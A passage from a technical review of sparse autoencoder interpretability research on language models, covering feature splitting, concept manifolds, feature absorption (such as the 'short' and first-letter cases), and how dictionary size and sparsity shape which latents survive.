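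The comparison in the first row favors SASA, though. Dalili and Mahdavi predicted the weekday from one SASA group or up to six ordinary latents, and they required each group or latent to fire on at least half of the family's examples. An SAE with one latent for each weekday would identify the day perfectly, but the test would exclude all of those latents because each would fire on only about a seventh of the examples. The result shows that broad ordinary latents carry less detail than a SASA group, but it doesn't show that the fine latents have lost that detail.

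Their steering experiments are better evidence that a group corresponds to something in the model. They gave Mistral-7B a sentence that names a month, then the same sentence again, stopping just before the month. The model gave month names a combined probability of 86%. Removing the month group's directions from the activation at the earlier name cut this to 41%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 86%. In similar sentences with an unrelated noun in place of the month, adding the group's vector at twice its usual strength raised the probability of month names from 6% to 79%. These results show that the subspace affects the model's predictions, but not whether the model represents the months as one circular feature or as twelve features that happen to lie close together.

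### How ordinary SAEs cover a curve

A feature's values can also lie on a curve or curved surface, which researchers call a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found smooth curves in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures and days, and a curved surface for colours. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE could represent such a feature:

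- In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the space that contains the curve. The same latents fire for every value, and their strengths give the position.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and latents for different stretches rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many latents overlap on each stretch, and no small set accounts for the whole curve.

Of the three patterns, capture, shattering and dilution, only shattering looks like a clean split. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes, and saw all three patterns as they changed the number of active latents. Capture worked best when about four latents could be active. The shapes shattered with fewer and became diluted with more.

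They then trained five types of SAE on Llama and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each feature, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the curve the chosen set could reconstruct. If the SAE had captured a three-dimensional curve, about three latents would have been enough. Reconstruction kept improving well past that number, so they place these SAEs in the dilution category. Different latents still dominated in different regions of a curve, such as different parts of the ring for the days of the week.

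In their theory, capture is possible if the dictionary contains directions that span the feature's space and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. An idealized decoder will then find the right small set of latents. For a two-dimensional feature, the cosine between any two directions must be below one third. A dictionary that has already divided the circle into 32 arcs fails this condition by a wide margin, so the guarantee no longer holds once splitting has begun.

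If dilution is common, decoder angles are a poor guide to which latents belong together, because latents that jointly reconstruct an activation can have nearly perpendicular decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of colours, days and temperature, and tested which measures could sort the nine into the right groups. Decoder cosine failed, and two measures based on which latents fire together did best, though nine latents are a small sample. One of these was the Ising model, which estimates how directly the firing of each pair of latents is linked, after accounting for all the others. Latents that capture a curve jointly have positive links, those that shatter it have negative links, and dilution produces a mixture.

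When applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and a scale of uncertainty in scientific measurement, although none of these topics had been specified in advance. A search based on decoder cosines alone might have missed such groups.

### Curvature and the gain from a larger dictionary

If many features are curved, a larger dictionary should bring smaller gains where the activations are more complicated. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this in 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used a formula from Gao and colleagues for the reconstruction error $L$ of a dictionary with $n$ latents at a fixed sparsity:

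$$L = A\,n^{-\alpha} + B$$

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows, and $B$ is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of about 0.18 at one layer of GPT-4, so doubling the dictionary cuts the removable part of the error by about 12%. Zaher and colleagues found that $\alpha$ varies a good deal between layers.

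They compared it with the shape of each layer's activations. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can vary in its immediate neighbourhood. Curvature measures how far nearby activations depart from a flat plane. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in $\alpha$ between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. Layers with higher curvature or intrinsic dimension gained less from larger dictionaries. Both measures change with depth, so the researchers also tried to predict $\alpha$ in blocks of layers they had left out, and the measures of shape did better than formulas based on depth.

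Intrinsic dimension and curvature are closely related in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues used 150 artificial manifolds to separate their effects. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with dictionary size, and curvature explained only 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

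The two sets of results can be reconciled, because curvature may predict $\alpha$ in Gemma mainly because it raises $B$. At most layers, Gemma Scope has only two dictionary sizes that can be compared, too few to estimate $B$, so the researchers had to treat it as zero. If a curved layer has a large $B$, its error levels off sooner and the estimated $\alpha$ is too low. The larger SAEs also had different amounts of training, which could affect the comparison.

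The results from Zaher and colleagues are what one would expect if larger dictionaries used many of their latents to cover ever shorter stretches of curves. But the study measured reconstruction error rather than splits, and the shape of a whole layer can differ from the shape of any one feature in it. A more direct test would be to count narrow, overlapping latents in each layer and check whether they are most common where curvature is high.

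### Telling a hierarchy from a continuous scale

A hierarchy and a continuous scale would leave different traces in the decoder directions, at least in clean cases.

| Property | Hierarchy | Continuous scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines between siblings | All similar, near the square of the coarse–fine cosine | High for neighbours, lower or negative for distant values |
| Dimensions that the fine directions span | Increase with the number of siblings | Stay fixed |
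| Effect of a still larger dictionary | Splitting stops when every child concept has a latent | Splitting continues as long as it lowers the error |
| Effect of a new random seed | The same child concepts return | The boundaries between latents move |

The second row is the easiest to check. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions in published SAEs and counted how many dimensions account for 80% of the variation within each group. A typical group had 2.2 times as many latents as dimensions in GPT-2 and 1.7 times as many in Mistral-7B. These ratios are evidence of shared low-dimensional features, but weaker evidence than they seem, because with an 80% cutoff even a group of perpendicular directions would have a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5.

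The fourth row fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents differ between runs but occupy much the same region. There are many equally good ways to divide a circle into 32 arcs, and a new seed can produce any of them. Bhalla and colleagues suggest the same explanation for unstable dictionaries. But a dictionary might also change with the seed because it merges the features of a hierarchy in different combinations, so instability alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

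Firing patterns are ambiguous as well. Latents that divide a curve into segments rarely fire together, but the same would be true of latents for birds and fish. The two cases should differ in which latents overlap. Each latent along a curve should sometimes fire with one or two neighbours but not with the rest, while the children of a broad concept should have no such order.

Steering could provide a more direct test. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This is weak evidence, since predictions could also change gradually along a path between two unrelated concepts. It would be stronger evidence if a point between the latents for the 1950s and the 1970s made the model predict the 1960s, while nothing comparable should happen halfway between "case citation" and "contract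 clause".

In most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues examined, some latents responded to the last digit of a year, firing on one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. The SAEs had divided what looks like a single scale partly by period and partly by how people write the number, so even years may not show clearly what geometry links a coarse latent to the fine ones.

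## Why does a broad latent stop firing on some of its own cases?

When a narrow latent's direction contains the broad latent's direction, the two can't both fire at full strength, because the reconstruction would then include the shared part twice. In a clean split, the larger dictionary no longer has the broad latent, so this conflict doesn't arise. But sometimes the broad latent remains and fires on most of its cases, while a narrow latent fires in its place on a few and supplies the broad direction there. Chanin and colleagues named this "feature absorption" and treat it as a harmful kind of splitting.

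A larger dictionary might keep the "legal text" latent and add one for the Miranda warning, which American police read to suspects. If the new latent's direction includes the "legal text" direction, the "legal text" latent can stop firing on Miranda warnings without making the reconstruction worse. Someone who checked only the passages where the "legal text" latent fires would miss this gap, because those passages are all legal text. They would need to check legal passages where it doesn't fire.

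The lower-case and capital "L" latents each follow a rule that a person can see, and together they cover what a single "starts with L" latent would. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this split a problem, and for some purposes two latents may be more useful than one. Absorption, by contrast, leaves exceptions that look arbitrary. For example, a "starts with S" latent can fire on most S words but not on "short", which nobody would expect from its label.

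### A toy model with four features

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues built a small artificial example. It has four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, so there is no superposition. Feature 0 is present in 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always at strength 1. Each input is the sum of the directions of the features present. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs, using an L1 penalty.

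When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them exactly, with one latent for each. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, just as a text can't contain "short" without containing a word that starts with S. They changed nothing else, so feature 1 still occurred in 5% of inputs.

| Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | Feature 0 without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
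| Latent 1 | Feature 1 | Features 0 and 1 together |
| The other two | Feature 2 or feature 3 | The same feature |

Latent 0's decoder direction still matches feature 0 exactly, and the latent never fires when feature 0 is absent. But it doesn't fire when feature 1 is also present, which is a fifth of feature 0's cases. Its F1 score is still 0.89, high enough that it could be mistaken for a good "feature 0" latent.

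### Why the loss rewards absorption

Let $p$ be the share of inputs that contain both the parent and the child, and $q$ the share that contain only the parent. Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, so only the average total activation matters:

$$\text{separate latents: } 2p + q$$
$$\text{absorption: } \sqrt{2}\,p + q$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the absorbing latent's direction must have length one, as in the earlier example of "blue square". In the toy model, $p$ is 0.05 and $q$ is 0.20, so absorption lowers the total from 0.30 to 0.27. The proof by Chanin and colleagues allows a longer direction, which lowers the total further, to $p + q$. They also show that the penalty falls steadily as the child's latent takes over more of the parent's direction. Training can therefore move from no absorption to full absorption in small steps that each lower the loss.

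Merging "blue" and "square" brings the same saving, but absorption doesn't need a larger dictionary. A latent for "blue square" must be added, because blue circles and red squares still need latents of their own. In absorption, the child never occurs without its parent, so a merged latent can replace the child's latent. This explains why four latents were enough for absorption in the toy model, and why it appeared only when one feature implied another.

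The objection to the earlier version of the toy model, with two pairs of features, also applies to this one. Feature 1 never occurs alone and all strengths are exactly 1, so one could equally say that the data contains two features that never occur together and that the SAE found both.

In the first of two further experiments by Chanin and colleagues, the strength of feature 0 varies, so the two features can be told apart in the data, but the SAE still absorbs most of the parent.

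| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Activation of parent's latent | Activation of child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent always adds the parent and child features in the same proportion, so it can't adjust when the parent feature's strength changes. It supplies about 0.78 of the parent feature, and the parent's latent fires weakly to supply the rest. When the parent feature's strength falls to 0.75, there is nothing left to supply, so the parent's latent stops firing. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

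In the second experiment, the child feature appears without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. Absorption is weaker but still occurs, and the parent's latent fires at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features are present. So the parent's latent can become unreliable even if the parent isn't present every time the child is.

TopK SAEs can also gain from absorption, as they can from merging. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, on data with twelve features. A parent was present in 40% of inputs, its child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of all inputs. An input therefore contained 2.14 features on average, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents per input. Absorption reduces the number it needs to 1.90, and the SAE did absorb the parent. The experiment doesn't show whether it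 would still have done so if the limit had been high enough for every feature.

### The word "short"

Nobody can list all the features in a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues needed a concept for which they could check every case. They chose the first letter of a word, which anyone can look up. Each of the thousands of words that start with S is a possible child of "starts with S". Gemma 2 2B also represents this information, since it names first letters with high accuracy even though it receives a word as a numbered token that doesn't show the spelling.

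The researchers gave the model two solved examples and then a new word, and asked for its first letter. They took the activation at the new word and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. They then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder weights were most similar to each probe. Most letters had one or two latents that stood out, but no SAE's latents detected letters as well as the probes did. The letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 seldom fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones, and the reverse was true in SAEs with a high L0.

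One example comes from an SAE on the model's fourth layer with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to fire on words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word as starting with S. Instead, latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, so most people would label it "the word 'short'" without considering spelling.

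The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so the two latents add about the same amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. A search based on decoder directions would almost certainly have missed this connection, since 0.12 is far below the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4 used in stitching. In the simple model of a split, a cosine this low means that the specific part of the direction is more than eight times as strong as the shared part.

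A small component might not affect the model's answer, so Chanin and colleagues tested whether this one does. They ablated each latent in turn by setting it to zero, and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6 points, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than half a point.

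That result alone could mean that the model works out the letter from the identity of the word. To rule this out, the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the test. If $d$ is the decoder direction and $s$ is the probe direction, both of length one, what remains is

$$d' = d - (d \cdot s)\,s$$

Because the cosine is only 0.12, $d'$ keeps more than 99% of the original length and nearly everything specific to "short". Yet ablating the latent now had no significant effect. The model's ability to identify "short" as starting with S therefore depends on the small part of latent 1085 that points along the S direction.

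### Counting absorbed words

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues count only clear cases. They first use the k-sparse probe to identify a letter's main latents, so that a clean split such as the one for L doesn't count as absorption. They then collect words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire, and estimate the effect of ablating each latent that does fire. A word counts as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 point and the latent responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

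Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S, and the main latents don't fire on 120 of them. If one other latent clearly represents the letter on 70 of these, the absorption rate is 70/1,000, or 7%. The remaining 50 misses don't count as absorption under this metric.

The metric probably underestimates the problem because it doesn't count words on which the main latent fires weakly, as in partial absorption, or words for which several latents share the letter's direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activation at the original word has little effect.

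Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate varied a lot between letters but had no clear trend across layers. It was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in SAEs with a lower L0. Both trends fit the explanation from the loss. A larger dictionary has room for latents for rarer words, and any of them can absorb a letter. A lower L0 increases the benefit of keeping a latent from firing. Zhang and colleagues describe hierarchy, absorption and polysemanticity as one relation at three levels of sparsity. If they are right, a weaker sparsity setting could remove absorption.

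### Results for different kinds of SAE

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether newer kinds of SAE avoid the problem. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They also replaced the yes-or-no count of absorbed words with a score that includes partial absorption. For each word, let $M$ be the amount of the letter's direction that the main latents supply and $A$ the amount that other latents supply. If the main latents supply less than the activation contains, the word's score is

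$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. If the main latents supply 0.3 and the others 0.1, the score is 0.25, whereas the original metric would have counted no absorption because a main latent fired. The new score needs no ablation, so it works at every layer.

But the new score also uses a looser criterion for absorbing latents. With Karvonen and colleagues' published settings, any latent with a positive component along the letter's direction contributes to $A$, however small that component is. Dozens of latents fire on each word, and some will overlap slightly with that direction by chance, so the scores may be too high. The trends are more reliable, because chance overlaps should increase when more latents fire, whereas measured absorption fell as L0 rose.

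Absorption increased in all seven kinds of SAE as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries. The trend continued in Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents. Over the same range, Karvonen and colleagues found better reconstruction and labels that predicted more accurately when a latent would fire. Someone who judged SAEs by those two measures would choose the larger dictionary and get more absorption.

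Too little training may explain part of the trend, since Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens regardless of its size, and a larger dictionary may need more. The results for Pythia 160M followed a different pattern, which they attribute to the smaller model handling concepts such as spelling less well.

### From letters to meanings

First letters are unusual concepts because they don't depend on context, whereas "apple" can mean a fruit or a phone company depending on the text around it. In the toy model, absorption was weaker when the child feature sometimes occurred without its parent, so absorption may affect context-dependent concepts less. The prompts also asked the model for a word's first letter, which matters little in most text. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs cover only concepts with reliable correct answers, a small part of what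 a model represents.

Absorption may be more common for meanings than for letters. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi extended the absorption test to ten families of concepts in ordinary text, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. On GPT-2, three kinds of ordinary SAE had average absorption scores between 46% and 55%. The BatchTopK SAE scored 25% on first letters, less than half its score on the concept families.

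Some of that difference may come from the test, which could count a clean split as absorption. If an SAE has a separate latent for every country, a probe limited to a few main latents will leave out most of the country latents. The averages also include partial absorption. In an SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found average absorption of 66% for first letters, but there were only 17% of words where none of the main latents fired and another latent represented the letter.

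*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently. It studies families such as fruits in Pythia 160M, and uses the word to mean that the latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared fruit direction. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to "short", where the narrow latent survived and the broad one lost a case. The paper also finds that decoder directions reflect such families, which is evidence of shared structure but doesn't show that broad latents miss cases.

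In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from three image-processing models and linked broad latents (parents) to narrower ones (children) that usually fire with them. In one hierarchy, birds were at the top, chickens below, and roosters, hens and eggs below those. They distinguish hard absorption, in which the parent is silent, from soft absorption, in which it fires, but more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Linking only latents that usually fire together excluded the worst cases of hard absorption, but even in the remaining pairs, the strengths of parent and child were poorly matched in a standard TopK SAE.

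Matryoshka SAEs had less hard absorption but were still prone to soft absorption. The pattern was similar for all three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to SAE training. A strong child with a weak parent can be correct, though. For example, a photograph may show an egg clearly but give little sign that a chicken laid it. Grandien and colleagues accept such exceptions for individual images, but expect the parent to be at least as strong as the child on average.

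## Does the broad latent return in a still larger dictionary?

The results on splitting and absorption suggest that a broad latent develops gaps or disappears as the dictionary grows. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg of Cornell University argue that this loss is temporary. If the dictionary is large enough and enough latents can fire at once, the broad latent should return and fire alongside the narrow ones. They call the temporary loss mesoscale feature splitting because it happens at intermediate dictionary sizes.

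### The postulate

The theory starts from a single postulate. A language model has a fixed set of $M$ features, called atoms, and atom $i$ has the direction $a_i$. Every activation is a sum of at most $K$ of them:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of atom $i$, which is zero for all but $K$ atoms. $M$ can be much larger than the number of dimensions, but $K$ has to be small. The directions must also differ enough for $x$ to determine the strengths. Formally, for any list of coefficients $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

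$$\|v_1 a_1 + \dots + v_M a_M\| \geq \gamma\,\|v\|$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. Otherwise two different sets of atoms could add up to the same activation.

Suppose such a set of atoms exists and every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with enough variety in their strengths. Peng and colleagues prove that no dictionary can then describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ latents at a time, and that any dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents will need at least $2K$ for some activations.

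The nine latents for colour–shape pairs don't contradict the theorem, even though they describe a blue square with one latent instead of two. The theorem doesn't apply to them because no shape in that example has two colours, and because one latent for "blue square" is exact only if blue and square are always present in the same proportion. Whether the theorem applies to real features therefore depends on how freely they combine.

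### Which atoms a dictionary finds

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than the model has atoms. Under the recovery principle, the paper's main theorem, such an undersized dictionary finds the most frequent atoms first, and a larger one finds the same atoms plus some rarer ones.

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and number the atoms from most to least frequent. The tail beyond the first $m$ atoms is

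$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

A dictionary of $m$ latents will have a latent with nearly the same direction as atom $i$, firing on nearly the same inputs, if

$$p_i \geq C \cdot T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. In words, the atom has to be $C$ times as common as all the atoms in the tail put together. As the dictionary grows, the tail shrinks and more atoms meet the condition.

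Suppose the frequency of atom $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is about $1/m$ on the same scale. If $C$ were 1, the theorem would guarantee the 22 most frequent atoms in a dictionary of 512 latents and the 362 most frequent in one of 131,072.

The proof's actual values of $C$ are much worse. If $K$ is 32, $C$ has more than 3,000 digits, so the guarantee applies only when the tail is practically empty. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem gives a reason to expect a pattern, but we can't use it to predict the dictionary size at which a particular latent will return.

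The team checked the theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so the doubts are about the assumptions. For any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other. The atoms' strengths must vary over a full range in every combination. Training must find a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The SAE must also let exactly $K$ latents fire, and nobody knows $K$ for a real model.

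A less obvious assumption is that the directions in the learned dictionary meet the same condition as those of the atoms. This excludes a dictionary with one latent for "the", one for physics and one for the two combined, because the third direction is a sum of the other two. It also excludes a dictionary that covers a circle with 32 directions. A real SAE can learn either kind of dictionary.

### The version for hierarchies

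A child concept never occurs without its parent, which breaks the first assumption. A second theorem therefore covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. It guarantees a latent for the parent and one for each child if the parent is at least $C$ times as common as all the families beyond the first $m/3$ combined. The number is divided by three because each family needs three latents.

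This version guarantees when the latents fire, but not what their directions are. The parent's latent can fire more strongly when a child is present, as long as the child's direction subtracts the excess.

Absorption instead adds the parent's direction to the child's latent and makes the parent's latent fire less. The theorem excludes this by assuming that a child can be much stronger than its parent. Suppose the parent has strength 0.3 and the child 0.9. If the child's latent adds both directions equally, it supplies 0.9 of the parent, and the parent's latent would have to fire at −0.6 to correct this, which ReLU doesn't allow. But if the parent is always at least as strong as the child, the correction is never negative, and absorption reconstructs everything perfectly. The theorem thus rests on an assumption about the relative strengths of broad and narrow features in real activations.

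### Pet, dog and cat

Peng and colleagues illustrate the loss and return of a broad latent with three atoms, one each for pet, dog and cat. What an SAE learns depends on how many latents it has for these atoms. The numbers in the table are for the case where dogs and cats are equally common, the three directions are perpendicular with length one, and every atom present has strength 1.

| Latents for the family | What they represent | Is there a latent for all pets? | Latents active per input | Squared error |
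|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly pet, with some dog and cat | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Pet + dog, pet + cat | No | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Pet, dog, cat | Yes | 2 | 0 |

The single latent fires on every input about a pet, so it looks like a "pet" latent even though it is a blend. With two latents, both contain the pet direction, but neither fires on both dogs and cats. With three, each atom (pet, dog and cat) can have its own latent.

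The last step doesn't always happen, however. In this example two latents already reconstruct everything, and adding a third only doubles the number that fire on each input. The third becomes useful when the strengths vary. If pet has strength 1 and dog 0.5, the "pet + dog" latent leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate latents leave none. An SAE that can activate one more latent should then separate them. One that is already at its limit may do better to keep the blend and use the spare latent for something else. A broad latent can therefore disappear because the dictionary is too small or because too few latents can fire at once.

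The paper calls such blends molecules. Some mix atoms that people wouldn't group together. For example, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, and some texts about the Transformers franchise, for which the largest dictionary has separate latents.

### How many latents survive

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, and about 90 million questions, answers and other passages. For each model they trained nine TopK SAEs, doubling the number of latents each time, from 512 to 131,072.

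If the recovery principle is right, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. The team matched decoder directions one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries.

For Gemini, the team also retrained three of the dictionaries with a different random seed, which shows how much of the loss is unrelated to dictionary size.

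| Latents | Matched in every larger dictionary | Matched in a dictionary of the same size with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 54.5% |

At 32,768 latents, going to a larger dictionary loses only slightly more latents than changing the seed. (The rows aren't directly comparable, because the smallest dictionary has eight larger ones to match and the 32,768-latent dictionary has only two.)

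A threshold of 0.7 is lenient here, because a fine latent can be that similar to the coarse latent it split from, and the test would then count the coarse latent as having survived. Correlations between activation values are a better guide, and by that measure 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents survived from 4,096 upwards.

Most latents in a small dictionary therefore seem to persist in larger ones. This is compatible with the stitching results of Leask and colleagues, who also found many near-copies between dictionaries of different sizes. The dispute is about the minority that don't persist.

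More frequent latents were more likely to survive, as the theory predicts. In the 16,384- to 65,536-latent dictionaries, a randomly chosen survivor was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-survivor 80% to 92% of the time. But rare latents are also less likely to reappear with a new seed, which could explain the pattern more simply.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of text collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%. All these SAEs had the same size and sparsity, so differences in either cannot explain the result. But a blend of atoms could also recur if the same atoms often occur together in both collections.

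### Broad and narrow latents together

The most direct challenge to the idea that latents only get finer comes from three sets of labelled categories:

- 200,000 English words, grouped by their first letter and their first two letters
- about 69,000 cities and towns, grouped by country and continent
- about 123,000 species, grouped at six levels from kingdom to genus

For each category, the team chose the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 score on half the examples, then scored them on the other half. At every level, from broad categories such as kingdoms and continents to narrow ones, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

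In the test for places, the texts included a question about which continent or country a city was in, because without it no dictionary of any size detected continents reliably. The question may strengthen the broad feature, which according to the theory also makes absorption harder.

The team also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for pairs of latents in which the broader one usually fires when the narrower one does. They found 114,762 such pairs, some of which form chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns and music to jazz to John Coltrane. This is clear evidence that a large dictionary can contain broad latents as well as narrow ones. The broad latents may still have gaps, though, because a pair could qualify even if the broader latent missed a quarter of the narrower one's cases.

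### The letter "a"

In the paper's clearest example, a Gemini latent for words that start with "a" is lost and then returns. The table gives each latent's recall, the share of words with a given prefix on which it fires.

| Dictionary size | Latent | Recall on "ab" | Recall on "ah" | Recall on "ap" | Recall on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Broad "a" | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
| 2,048 | Broad "a" | 0.236 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.388 |
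| 2,048 | Narrow "ab" | 0.873 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 131,072 | Broad "a" | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.980 |
| 131,072 | Narrow "ab" | 0.749 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle dictionary, the broad latent misses most words that start with "ab", and a narrow latent fires on them instead. In the largest dictionary, both latents fire on these words. The middle stage looks more like absorption than like the two-latent stage of the pet example, because a broad latent still fires on every "ah" word.

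The narrow "ab" latent at size 2,048 can be written as a molecule, about 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. This fits the theory, but the calculation treats the largest dictionary's latents as atoms from the start.

The angles between latents are more independent evidence. Latents that share a parent's direction should have positive cosines with one another, while separate atoms can be almost perpendicular. Among 22 latents for prefixes that start with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest.

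### Was it size or sparsity?

Peng and colleagues increased $k$, the number of latents allowed to fire, along with dictionary size. They set it to 32 in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 in the next three sizes, and 128 in the two largest, so the fall in the median cosine coincided with a doubling of $k$. The largest Gemini SAE also had twice as much training as the others.

To separate the two causes, the team retrained the dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents with $k = 128$, and the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may happen mainly because $k$ is too small.

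In the example of the letter "a", $k$ stayed at 32 as the dictionary grew from 512 to 2,048 latents, so a larger dictionary did lose most of the broad latent when few latents could fire. As it grew from 2,048 to 131,072, $k$ increased too, so either change could have brought the broad latent back. The 35 SAEs that the team trained on embeddings can't be used to separate these explanations, because none combines $k = 32$ with more than 4,096 latents, and at $k = 128$ there was no loss to reverse.

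But when the 4,096-latent dictionaries had $k = 128$, the share of their latents with a match in every larger dictionary fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. Changing $k$ also changed more of the Gemini dictionary than changing the seed did. Only 72.0% of the latents at $k = 32$ had a match at $k = 128$, compared with 87.0% between seeds.

### What goes wrong when too few latents can fire

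In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) explain why $k$ matters so much. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice, where a lower value gives a sparser but somewhat less accurate code. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present in an input, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong latents.

Their smallest experiment has five features with perpendicular directions, and an average of two are present per input. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then started another SAE from that solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first one. When the first feature tended to occur without the others, those latents picked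 up a negative part of it. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them.

Reconstruction error causes this, so it happens even without an L1 penalty. One of their examples has two features of strength 1. On 40% of inputs only the first is present, on another 40% both are, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. With one latent per feature, the SAE misses one of the two features whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. With one latent for the first feature and another for the sum of both, the error would be zero. The first feature is a parent and the second its child, so the solution with less error absorbs the parent.

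In a larger experiment with 50 features, about 11 were present at a time. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one the researchers built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, it did best near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features present in an input. A larger dictionary covers more of the features in each input, so it needs more active latents. This complicates the usual advice to hold sparsity constant when comparing sizes. As a dictionary grows at a fixed $k$, it can end up with too few active latents, and that shortage may cause splits that seem to come from size.

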